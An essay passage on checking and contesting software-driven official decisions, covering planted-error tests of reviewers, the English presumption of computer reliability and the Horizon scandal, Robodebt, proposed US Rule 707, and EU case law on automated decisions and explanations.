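An agency can measure its reviewers by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The agency knows the right answer, at least for factual errors, because it created the error. It should plant errors in closed cases, or intercept the decisions before they take effect, so that nobody loses a benefit because of a test. Occasional planted errors may also make reviewers less likely to relax when software is nearly always right.

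Planted errors give a more precise estimate of an office's detection rate than of one official's. If an official catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If 50 similar officials catch 600 of 1,000, the range for the office is about 57% to 63%.

Equal paperwork means that accepting an output takes as much justification as rejecting it. The Home Office's IPIC tool did not work this way, and neither does Catalonia's RisCanvi, where a second person must approve any change to the software's assessment. That extra step may not explain why officials there rarely disagree with the software, since Allegheny's workers also needed a supervisor's approval and overrode their tool far more often. The annotation experiment described earlier suggests that equal paperwork would help somewhat. Nobody appears to have tested it on officials, and Green lists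 written reasons for overrides among the practices that still need evaluation.

All of these measures take time. An official who handles 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes per case, and writing a two-minute reason for every decision would leave five. That may be enough to check one payroll record, but it is far too little for a long file. In the Home Office pilot, each asylum transcript took about 72 minutes, so an official could get through five in seven hours, or eight with AI summaries.

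Suppose the official spends two minutes on each of 60 such cases and uses the remaining five hours to read four files in full. If three of the day's 60 outputs are wrong and only a full reading reveals the error, she will find one wrong output a week on average and miss 14. She could improve on this by choosing files where an error would do the most harm, but training would not give her time to read the other 56.

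Barot reports that very short deliberation leads people to follow the algorithm closely, but the results of the pathology experiment described earlier were more mixed. More time is still likely to help, especially when the evidence is lengthy, but how much it would help officials is unknown.

Publishing override rates would at least show outsiders whether officials ever disagree with the software. Some official guidance already treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. But an override rate, like an agreement rate, does not show whether officials rejected the right outputs. Requiring a minimum override rate would be worse, because officials could meet it by rejecting good advice. Green adds that if an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. An agency that plants errors in the software's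 outputs could more usefully publish what share of the wrong outputs its officials overrode, and what share of the correct ones.

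## How the burden of proof shifts to the person accused by a computer

If no official catches a wrong output, it can end up in court as evidence. English criminal courts presume that computers are reliable, so a defendant may have to find a fault in the accuser's system.

### The English rule before and after 1999

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required whoever relied on a computer record, usually the prosecution, to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record.

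The section was less strict than its wording suggests. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld a shoplifting conviction in which a store detective had vouched for the shop's tills. The judges held that such a witness had to be familiar with how the computer worked but need not be a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It thought most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by someone typing in wrong data. It also pointed out that people often rely on records from computers they do not control and cannot vouch for. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have applied the common law presumption instead. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a minister describes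 the presumption as "'the computer is always right', unless someone can show it is not".

Under the presumption that a computer was working properly, the prosecution formally still has to prove guilt, and if the defendant shows only that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued in a February 2026 debate that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Whether she is right depends on how hard it is for defendants to produce evidence of a possible fault.

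### Why an outsider can rarely find the fault

Someone who doubts an accounting system's figures would want the full transaction log, including any entries that the supplier's staff made remotely. They would also want the supplier's list of known faults, its record of software changes and perhaps the source code. All of this belongs to the organisation that says money is missing, or to its supplier. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is therefore unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

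A defendant can ask the court to order disclosure, but judges usually want a reason to believe that the records matter. The best reason would be a specific fault, which the defendant cannot identify without the records. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, reports that courts often refuse such orders when computer evidence is in dispute. The defendant can then say little more than "I didn't take the money and I can't explain the figure", and a guilty person might give the same answer.

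The fact that computers are usually right is weak support for presuming that the records that end up in court are right. Suppose 10,000 shops balance their accounts one month. The software wrongly shows money missing at ten of them, and somebody has stolen cash at 20 others. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but it caused a third of the 30 shortfalls that an investigator will see.

### The Post Office and Horizon

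In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from a Fujitsu subsidiary, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of these branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If a sub-postmaster counted less than that, the difference was a shortfall.

A fault could create a shortfall in the accounts when no money was missing. In 2015, someone using Horizon at a branch linked to Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon registered four deliveries, or £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Four identical entries are fairly easy to spot, but other faults left nothing on the branch's screen to explain the difference.

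Horizon offered sub-postmasters no way to dispute a shortfall on screen. They could pay the difference or accept it as a debt, and they had to complete the accounts before the branch could start its next trading period. Some signed figures they did not believe because they needed to open the next day. Prosecutors could charge them with false accounting for doing so. Many pleaded guilty to avoid a theft charge, so no court tested the computer evidence in their cases.

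Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, disputed his figures and called the helpline dozens of times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. In 2007 the High Court held that because he had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and could not identify a fault in the Horizon computer system, so he lost. The court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

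Seema Misra had lawyers and an expert witness when the Post Office prosecuted her in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for data about Horizon and got only part of it. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had produced wrong figures in about 60 branches. Notes of the meeting recorded a worry that branches could cite the bug to blame Horizon for other discrepancies. Nobody told the defence about the bug, and the jury convicted her. The bug probably did not cause her shortfall, because it affected a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, but disclosing it would have undermined the prosecution's claim that the system was sound.

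The Post Office kept other evidence from defendants. Fujitsu had a log of known errors, and the Post Office was still resisting its disclosure when sub-postmasters sued. Fujitsu's engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In many prosecutions, the Post Office did not even obtain the detailed transaction data from Fujitsu that might have shown where a shortfall came from.

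A group of 555 former sub-postmasters got this evidence into court, according to Computer Weekly. Their case cost about £46 million in legal fees and funding, which no single defendant could have paid. Experts on both sides examined Fujitsu's error log and incident reports, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified about remote access. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, went through 29 suspected bugs one by one. He held that many had affected branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

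This judgment allowed the convicted sub-postmasters to appeal. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single ruling, finding that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". The Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a proven loss and left the accused to show that there had been no loss. The court upheld three other convictions because they did not depend on Horizon. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports over 900 wrongful convictions. In most of these cases, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

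The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's support, and its reviews of those cases were moving slowly in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### How much the presumption was to blame

DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the government blames the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence. This view has considerable merit. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and if the Post Office had obeyed it, Misra's lawyers could probably have rebutted the presumption.

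The history of an older program, Capture, also suggests that section 69 would not have been enough. Some branches used this accounting software in the 1990s, before Horizon and while section 69 was still in force. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that Capture's program was wrong and that the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing it. Prosecutors will certify a system if they sincerely believe in it or if they are dishonest. Long after the repeal, Fujitsu employees were still assuring courts in standard wording that Horizon had been operating properly.

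But the presumption made it much easier to withhold evidence. A prosecutor who must prove that a system works has to look into its faults, or at least find a witness who will answer questions about them. Under the presumption, the prosecutor can say nothing about the software, and the court will start by assuming that it worked.

### The review and the case for presuming

The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. Its main worry is practical, because computer evidence appears in a great many prosecutions, including high-volume ones such as driving offences. If there were 500,000 such cases a year and an engineer needed half an hour to vouch for the computer in each, more than 150 engineers would work full time, mostly confirming records that nobody disputes. Section 69 could also now cover text messages and social media posts. A guilty driver could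 demand proof that every device was reliable in the hope that the prosecution would give up.

This is a good argument against requiring proof in every case, but a weak one against requiring it when a defendant raises a serious dispute about the software. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, pointed to stricter rules abroad. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March 2026 debate, he said a minister had written to him that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison shows that stricter rules are possible, but because trials there work differently, it doesn't tell us how much of a burden such rules would be in England.

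Most reformers want something between section 69 and the present rule. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, then withdrew that amendment and proposed a milder one in March. The March amendment would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court was satisfied was reliable. Most speeding cases would have gone through without argument. The second category is the weakest, because a challenge to Horizon might have looked unreasonable to a judge in 2005, when the evidence supporting it was in Fujitsu's files. The amendment would therefore have depended heavily on the court rules it called for, which were meant to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge reliability.

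Under the IALS recommendations, the party relying on the computer would hand over its known error logs, records of changes and audits at the start. If these revealed problems, that party would have to prove that the problems had not affected the evidence. The other party would not have to identify a bug before seeing the error logs. An organisation that manages its software properly should already have these documents.

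Others would vary the rule with the type of evidence. PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes three levels of scrutiny and would move the burden of proving reliability to the prosecution. The Ministry of Justice suggests reforming the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances or the output of fraud detection software. It would exclude material that a device only records, such as photographs and emails. That distinction is sensible, but the ministry would also exclude breathalyser readings, which the device calculates. It may want to do so because of the number of drink-driving cases.

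So far the review has produced little. Chakrabarti withdrew her second amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that she preferred to use the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It then approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. In June it signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged.

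The draft is also narrow. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes it as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. One condition, in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, is proof that the information a person gave the machine was accurate, but the section expressly preserves the presumption that the machine was properly set. In a case like Dalmellington's, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone had correctly entered £8,000, but could still rely on the presumption that the software had counted it only once.

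### Robodebt

Proof that a computer worked as designed does not show that its output is correct, because the design itself may be wrong. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. Its software compared the income people had reported to the agency with the yearly totals that employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the yearly total into 26 equal parts.

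Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she has no income while on benefits.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,500 | A$750 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$750 |
| Whole year | A$19,500 | A$19,500 |

The yearly total and the arithmetic are correct, but the averaged figures show A$750 in each fortnight when she reported nothing, a total of A$9,750 that she did not earn in that period. Under the income test of the time, A$750 a fortnight would have cut a single person's unemployment benefit by about A$373. Over 13 fortnights the agency would claim back roughly A$4,840, and it often added a 10% penalty.

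Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. People on benefits often have casual or seasonal jobs, or have just lost a job, so the method was least accurate for the people the agency used it on most.

Before Robodebt, when the figures did not match, staff would often ask employers for payroll records, which the agency had a legal power to demand. Under the scheme, a letter asked the claimant to go online and confirm or correct her income details, and the software used the average if she did not reply. To correct the details, she might need payslips from an employer she had left years earlier, or one that had since closed. Some people never received the letter because it went to an old address. Leaving the checking to claimants made the scheme cheap, and the agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

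The agency could lawfully ask a claimant to explain a mismatch, but it could not lawfully claim a debt when its only evidence was an average. Under Australian social security law, a person owed money only if she had received more than she was entitled to, which depended on her actual income in each fortnight. The agency therefore needed evidence of that income. If another claimant had earned A$750 in every fortnight of the year and hidden it while on benefits, her yearly total would also have been A$19,500, and her average would have been the same as the honest claimant's. The agency could not show from the average that either woman owed anything, and a claimant's failure to find her payslips did not supply the missing evidence.

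Deanna Amato, a claimant, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, which declared it invalid in November 2019 because there was no evidence that she had earned her income at a constant rate. The government had conceded the point and agreed to the orders, so the judge did not have to decide a contested argument, but the reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on income averaging alone. In 2021 another judge of the court put the total unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more.

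A rule like section 69 would not have helped these people, because the computer had operated properly. A court or tribunal would have had to ask whether averaging was a reliable way to work out someone's fortnightly income.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. It is less clear that these requirements apply when the party offers a program's output with no expert to explain it.

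Proposed Rule 707, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) released for comment, would close this gap. Machine output offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's standard if the same conclusion from a human witness would. The rule would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments". If a prosecutor wanted to show a jury a face match, for example, the judge would first have to consider whether the software is reliable on photographs as blurred as the one in the case. The prosecutor would have to convince the judge that it is, so the defendant would not have to find a fault.

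Supporters say courts need the rule now. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports warnings from civil and criminal litigators that judges are already accepting AI evidence at face value. The existing rule on authenticating a computer process is a doubtful substitute. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this rule conflates whether evidence is genuine with whether it is reliable. A genuine printout from Horizon, for example, would still have shown the wrong balance.

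Williams (2026) reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department opposes proposed Rule 707 because it believes Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and the proposal addresses speculative future needs. The American Bar Association also calls the proposed rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Trial lawyers object in the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the term "machine-generated" is too broad, and the legal news site Above the Law points out that calculators and spreadsheets also generate numbers that lawyers use as evidence.

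These objections conflict, because a rule that only repeats existing law should not create much extra work. The objection that the rule is too broad is the better one, but new wording could fix that. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, has suggested "computer-generated conclusions", which would cover a face match but not an email. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) raises a harder problem, which is that Rule 702's vocabulary was written for human experts and fits machines badly. A lawyer can ask an expert in court why she preferred one method to another, but to examine software the lawyer has to test it or read its documentation, and the supplier may refuse access to both.

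The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. According to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), it declined to recommend action for now and revised the draft for further study, along with a separate proposal on deepfakes. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

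Even if the judiciary adopts Rule 707, the rule will not cover many of the decisions in which officials use software to accuse people. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence, and they do not bind state courts or benefits agencies. A face match that leads to an arrest, or a risk score that a judge sees at a bail hearing, would therefore not have to meet the new standard.

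## What a person needs in order to contest a machine's finding

Lee Castleton lost to the Post Office because he could not show what was wrong with its computer system. He did at least know what the figures were and that a computer had produced them. People who dispute a fraud flag or a risk score often know less than he did.

Suppose Nadia applies for a housing allowance. The agency's software estimates how likely each applicant is to have undeclared income, and the agency refuses anyone who scores above 60%. Nadia has declared all her income, but she scores 64%.

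### Six conditions

Nadia first has to know that the agency used software. If she doesn't, she may send in payslips when the problem is an address. Asylum applicants in Britain don't know when an AI tool summarises their interviews.

She also has to learn what result the software produced and why. The agency could admit in a letter that it used a program and add only that she "did not meet the criteria".

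Even a proper reason is of little use to a person who cannot see and correct the data behind it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a loan applicant who is told her credit history is insufficient. She understands the reason but cannot check whether the lender assessed her data accurately.

Nadia then has to reach someone who can make a fresh decision. In South Africa's grant appeals, the reviewer could not consider new evidence and had only the records that had caused the mistake. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that reviewers need information about the system when a person's result depends on it. Without that information, a reviewer who sees "64%" cannot question it.

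She needs enough time, and often help, as Robodebt's claimants did when they had to find old payslips.

Finally, she needs a remedy that corrects every linked record. The agency might pay her but leave "suspected undeclared income" in a database that the tax office also uses, or that someone will use to train next year's model.

Small gaps in these conditions add up. If each condition held for 80% of wrongly refused applicants, independently of the others, only about 26% would have all six. In practice the gaps probably fall on the same people, so more than 26% would have all six and the rest would lack several. This is a reason for caution about single measures of contestability. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025), for example, proposes a scale that combines over twenty criteria. If such a scale averages its criteria, a system with excellent explanations and no remedy could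 still score well.

### Four targets for a challenge

What Nadia needs to find out depends on what she thinks went wrong.

She may dispute the input. Her file lists four addresses in two years, but one belongs to another woman with the same name. With three addresses she would score 57%, so correcting the file would get her the allowance. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider this a strong ground, because an agency could reject it only by doubting its own model.

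Suppose instead that she did live at all four addresses, because her landlords kept selling. She can then dispute the inference. The software has learned that people who move often are more likely to hide income. That may be true on average, but she isn't hiding any. Her best evidence is information the software didn't use, such as complete bank statements.

She could also ask whether other models would give the same result. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, so they could have produced many equally good models. If 70 of 100 such models produce a refusal and 30 clear her, at least 30 are wrong about what her data warrant, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues would accept this as a ground for reversal. It seems to me a better reason to have someone examine her case than to pay her, because the split does not show which models are wrong, and such splits will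 often occur for applicants near the threshold.

Nadia might accept her 64% score but dispute the threshold. If the scores are accurate, 36 of every 100 people with her score have nothing undeclared, and the agency refuses them all. It could raise the threshold, or ask for bank statements before refusing anyone. Freiesleben and colleagues set such arguments aside and judge decisions by the agency's own standards. That makes their grounds hard for an agency to dismiss, but someone who thinks the standard itself is unfair cannot use them.

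She could also object to the agency using the system at all. Her allowance depends on her actual income, which the agency can check, so she may argue that the agency should not be predicting her honesty.

| Target | What Nadia needs to know | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the agency used and where each item came from | A caseworker |
| Inference | What counted against her, and whether equally good models disagree | A reviewer free to depart from the score |
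| Threshold | Where it lies, and the error rates there and at other settings | Whoever sets the agency's policy |
| Use of the system | Its purpose, its legal basis and how it performed against alternatives | The agency's leadership, a court or the legislature |

An appeals officer can usually deal only with the first two. Nadia could therefore be right about the threshold and still lose her appeal.

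### A right to contest, or a system built for it

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that American law should give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for whole systems. They classify possible versions of the right in two ways. A law can set precise rules, such as 30 days to object and 30 days for a reply, or a broad standard, such as a fair hearing, which courts interpret later. It can also cover only procedure or add substantive rights, such as a right to the allowance if the agency used false data.

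Precise rules have a clear advantage for someone without a lawyer, because Nadia can count 30 days and see that the agency is late. A standard works better for software that nobody foresaw. With procedural rights alone, she could get a prompt, polite hearing before an official who has no duty to change anything.

A right to contest a finding is also of little use if the system provides no way to exercise it. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, points out that people may lack the information they need to use a right to human intervention, and that the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada proposes contestability by design, which makes the means of contesting a requirement at every stage of a system's life. According to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, this approach emphasises designing the system with the people it is most likely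 to affect.

Horizon shows why systems should be designed to let people contest their findings, because a sub-postmaster could not dispute a shortfall on screen. In Nadia's case, the system would have to store the exact data and model version behind each refusal and let officials mark a fact as disputed. Even a well-designed system would still need staff to review its decisions. Pursuit warns that human review of algorithmic decisions may be too much work for a team of people, and an agency that bought software to save labour may not want to hire reviewers.

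### Whether an explanation is enough

An explanation is sometimes enough. If the letter says "you have had four addresses in two years", Nadia can spot the namesake's flat and send her tenancy agreements. The explanation works here because it reveals an input she knows is false.

Another common form of explanation is the counterfactual, which the eight American bail judges also saw. Nadia's might read, "We would have paid you if you had moved one fewer time." Researchers use counterfactuals mostly for recourse, helping people change their circumstances to get a better result next time. But Nadia wants the agency to correct a decision it has already made.

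Huang and Grote (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that many counterfactuals can be true at once. Perhaps the agency would also have paid Nadia if her rent had been £80 lower. An agency that wants to avoid a dispute can tell her about the rent and leave out the addresses. Giving her every counterfactual is hardly practical, since ten suspect facts can be changed in 1,023 combinations.

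An odd explanation also doesn't prove that the model erred in the person's own case, because the error may be in a similar case. Suppose the agency pays an applicant who is identical to Nadia except for having moved one time fewer. If two people that similar deserve the same answer, one of the answers is wrong, but it could be the other applicant's. Freiesleben and colleagues show that common explanation methods have this limit even when the person's intuition is correct.

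Whether that matters depends on what she has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. An odd explanation should often be enough for a review, and someone with access to the system can then look for the fault. If the agency demands conclusive proof before it will look, Nadia is in much the same position as the Horizon defendants.

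Stewart tried to test the claim with 168 legal cases about algorithms. Challengers who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with one of 11 for those who obtained none. Among those with evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. All four challengers who had detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may help a challenger both get access and win, as Stewart acknowledges. The coding may also account for part of the result, because in borderline cases Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with a good case. Well-resourced bodies, such as government agencies and public interest organisations, brought 85 of the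 120 resolved cases, so the survey provides little evidence about lone benefit claimants.

Still, the argument for letting people test the system does not depend on those numbers. Huang and Grote, Freiesleben and colleagues, and Stewart all propose letting the affected person submit changed facts and see what the software does. Nadia could remove one address and see her score fall to 57%. Stewart suggests a limit of 50 queries, and would allow access to fraud detection systems only through licensed representatives, presumably because a dishonest applicant could learn what to hide. This restriction is sensible, but Nadia would have to find a representative before she could run any tests.

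If an official signed the refusal, the person contesting it also needs to know how the official used the score. If the official says the score made no difference, Stewart replies that the agency should explain why it uses the software.

### What the explanation is for

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask why a litigant should get an explanation when a judge uses AI. If the purpose is to catch errors, the explanation has to be faithful to what the software did. A plausible account may be enough if the purpose is to respect the litigant as someone who can argue back, since judges also give reasons that people can debate without revealing everything that influenced them.

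They conclude that respect is not enough, because a litigant might feel heard after receiving a friendly explanation while the system behind it went on treating her unjustly. Such explanations would be "procedural sedatives". *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) gives this worry some support. It found that explanations and appeal mechanisms made people see automated decisions as fairer. This is good if the appeals work, but people's sense of fairness cannot show whether the appeals work.

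Metikoš and van Domselaar therefore want explanations that are faithful and specific to the case, even if courts sometimes have to use a simpler and less accurate model. If that model makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 cases, litigants have to catch more than 20 extra mistakes for the total to fall. They suggest that litigants' contributions could improve accuracy overall, but offer no evidence that this would happen. Simpler models aren't always less accurate, though, since the two-input model matched COMPAS.

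### What affected people ask for

Most theories of contestability were written without asking the people concerned. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter from their city accusing them of illegal holiday letting, threatening a penalty of up to €21,750 and giving them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw how much each fact had added to their risk, such as 3.87 for the street code.

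The numbers did not impress the participants. They all wanted a concrete reason first. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not care how the system worked, because they could not see how to use the information. Those interested in how the model was developed were mainly people who had worked on AI fairness. Some participants began to question the system itself only when they imagined that they had never let the property, since it is hard to prove that something did not happen.

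They generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They also thought it unfair to be responsible for correcting the machine's mistakes. One suggested that the city call people before sending any warning, and a few wanted compensation for the time they lost.

The participants all had degrees and owned or rented property they could let, and nobody had really accused them. Some admitted that they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. A benefit claimant whose rent is due soon would probably have even less patience for it.

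### Individual and collective challenges

Even a well-designed appeal process helps only the people who use it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users of online platforms had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no reply. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that contesting takes money, time and knowledge, and that courts may use AI most in disputes where people have little of these, such as welfare cases.

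Suppose Nadia's agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 100 of those 1,000 appeal and 80 win, 920 wrong refusals remain. The agency can truthfully report that appeals overturned fewer than 1% of its refusals, and it can keep using the software unchanged.

Auditors can examine thousands of decisions, regardless of who complains, and find that the threshold excludes too many honest people who move often. Nadia could never see that from her own file. But an audit does not settle her case because, as Stewart points out, a finding about average disparities does not show whether an individual refusal was wrong.

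Group claims spread the cost, as the 555 sub-postmasters showed. Yurrita and colleagues' participants preferred to clear up their own cases individually but thought it more feasible to challenge the system with others. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for the law to recognise group rights to contest AI systems. But people refused by the same software may never learn of one another, and a settlement that suits most of them may not account for someone whose case is unusual.

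Individual challenges remain useful partly because they show others where to look for errors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that disputing one decision can uncover systemic errors and save the government money in the long run. Someone has to act on the result for this to happen. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules.

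The agency could also review similar cases automatically. Once Nadia proves that the agency confused her with a namesake, it could search for every refusal in which it matched records by name alone, and reopen those cases without waiting for anyone to appeal. This would work well for faulty inputs and thresholds, which can be found in the agency's data. It would do less for people whose bank statements disprove a bad inference, because the agency has to see each person's statements. The agency would also have to record why Nadia won, because if a caseworker quietly pays her to close the file, nobody will know what to search for.

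## Which legal rights to contest exist and where they stop

If Nadia's agency will not reopen her case, the law may be able to make it do so. In the European Union and Britain, that depends largely on whether a person or a program made the decision. American constitutional law does not make that distinction, but it protects people only against certain losses, and courts have applied it unevenly to software.

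### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It would apply if software alone refused Nadia's allowance. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reads the article as a prohibition, so the refusal would be unlawful unless an exception applied, even if she had never objected to automation.

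A public agency will usually rely on the exception for decisions that EU or national law authorises. The article lists minimum rights for the other two exceptions, contract and consent: to obtain human intervention, to put one's point of view and to contest the decision. The Court has said that authorising laws must provide these rights too. Nadia could therefore insist that a person look at her case, although the article does not specify how closely.

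If a caseworker refuses an applicant after seeing an algorithm's score, Article 22 of the GDPR would usually not apply. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who denies a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The article would not protect the applicant unless the employee merely rubber-stamped the recommendation. Guidelines from European data protection authorities add that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough.

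Courts can enforce the right to meaningful human involvement in automated decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the dismissals, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what they did or what qualified them to do it. The ruling is encouraging for people contesting such decisions, since the company had to produce the evidence. However, they would still have to suspect that the review was superficial before they could sue over it.

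Police and prosecutors in the EU follow a separate directive, which contains a similar rule about decisions based solely on automated processing.

### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

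The Court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so the score affected the woman significantly even if a bank employee signed the refusal.

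The Court also reasoned that a narrower reading would have left her with no way to get an explanation. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation. The bank might owe her one but generally could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling entitled her to information and also restricted scoring itself. If a score is an automated decision, producing it is forbidden unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that the national statute on credit scoring was a valid authorisation, and the CJEU left that court to decide the question.

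### What an explanation must contain

A right to an explanation gives little protection if the company can choose what to explain. The Court addressed this problem in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

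An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done its duty. A court-appointed expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

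The Court required less than the expert but much more than the company had offered. CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

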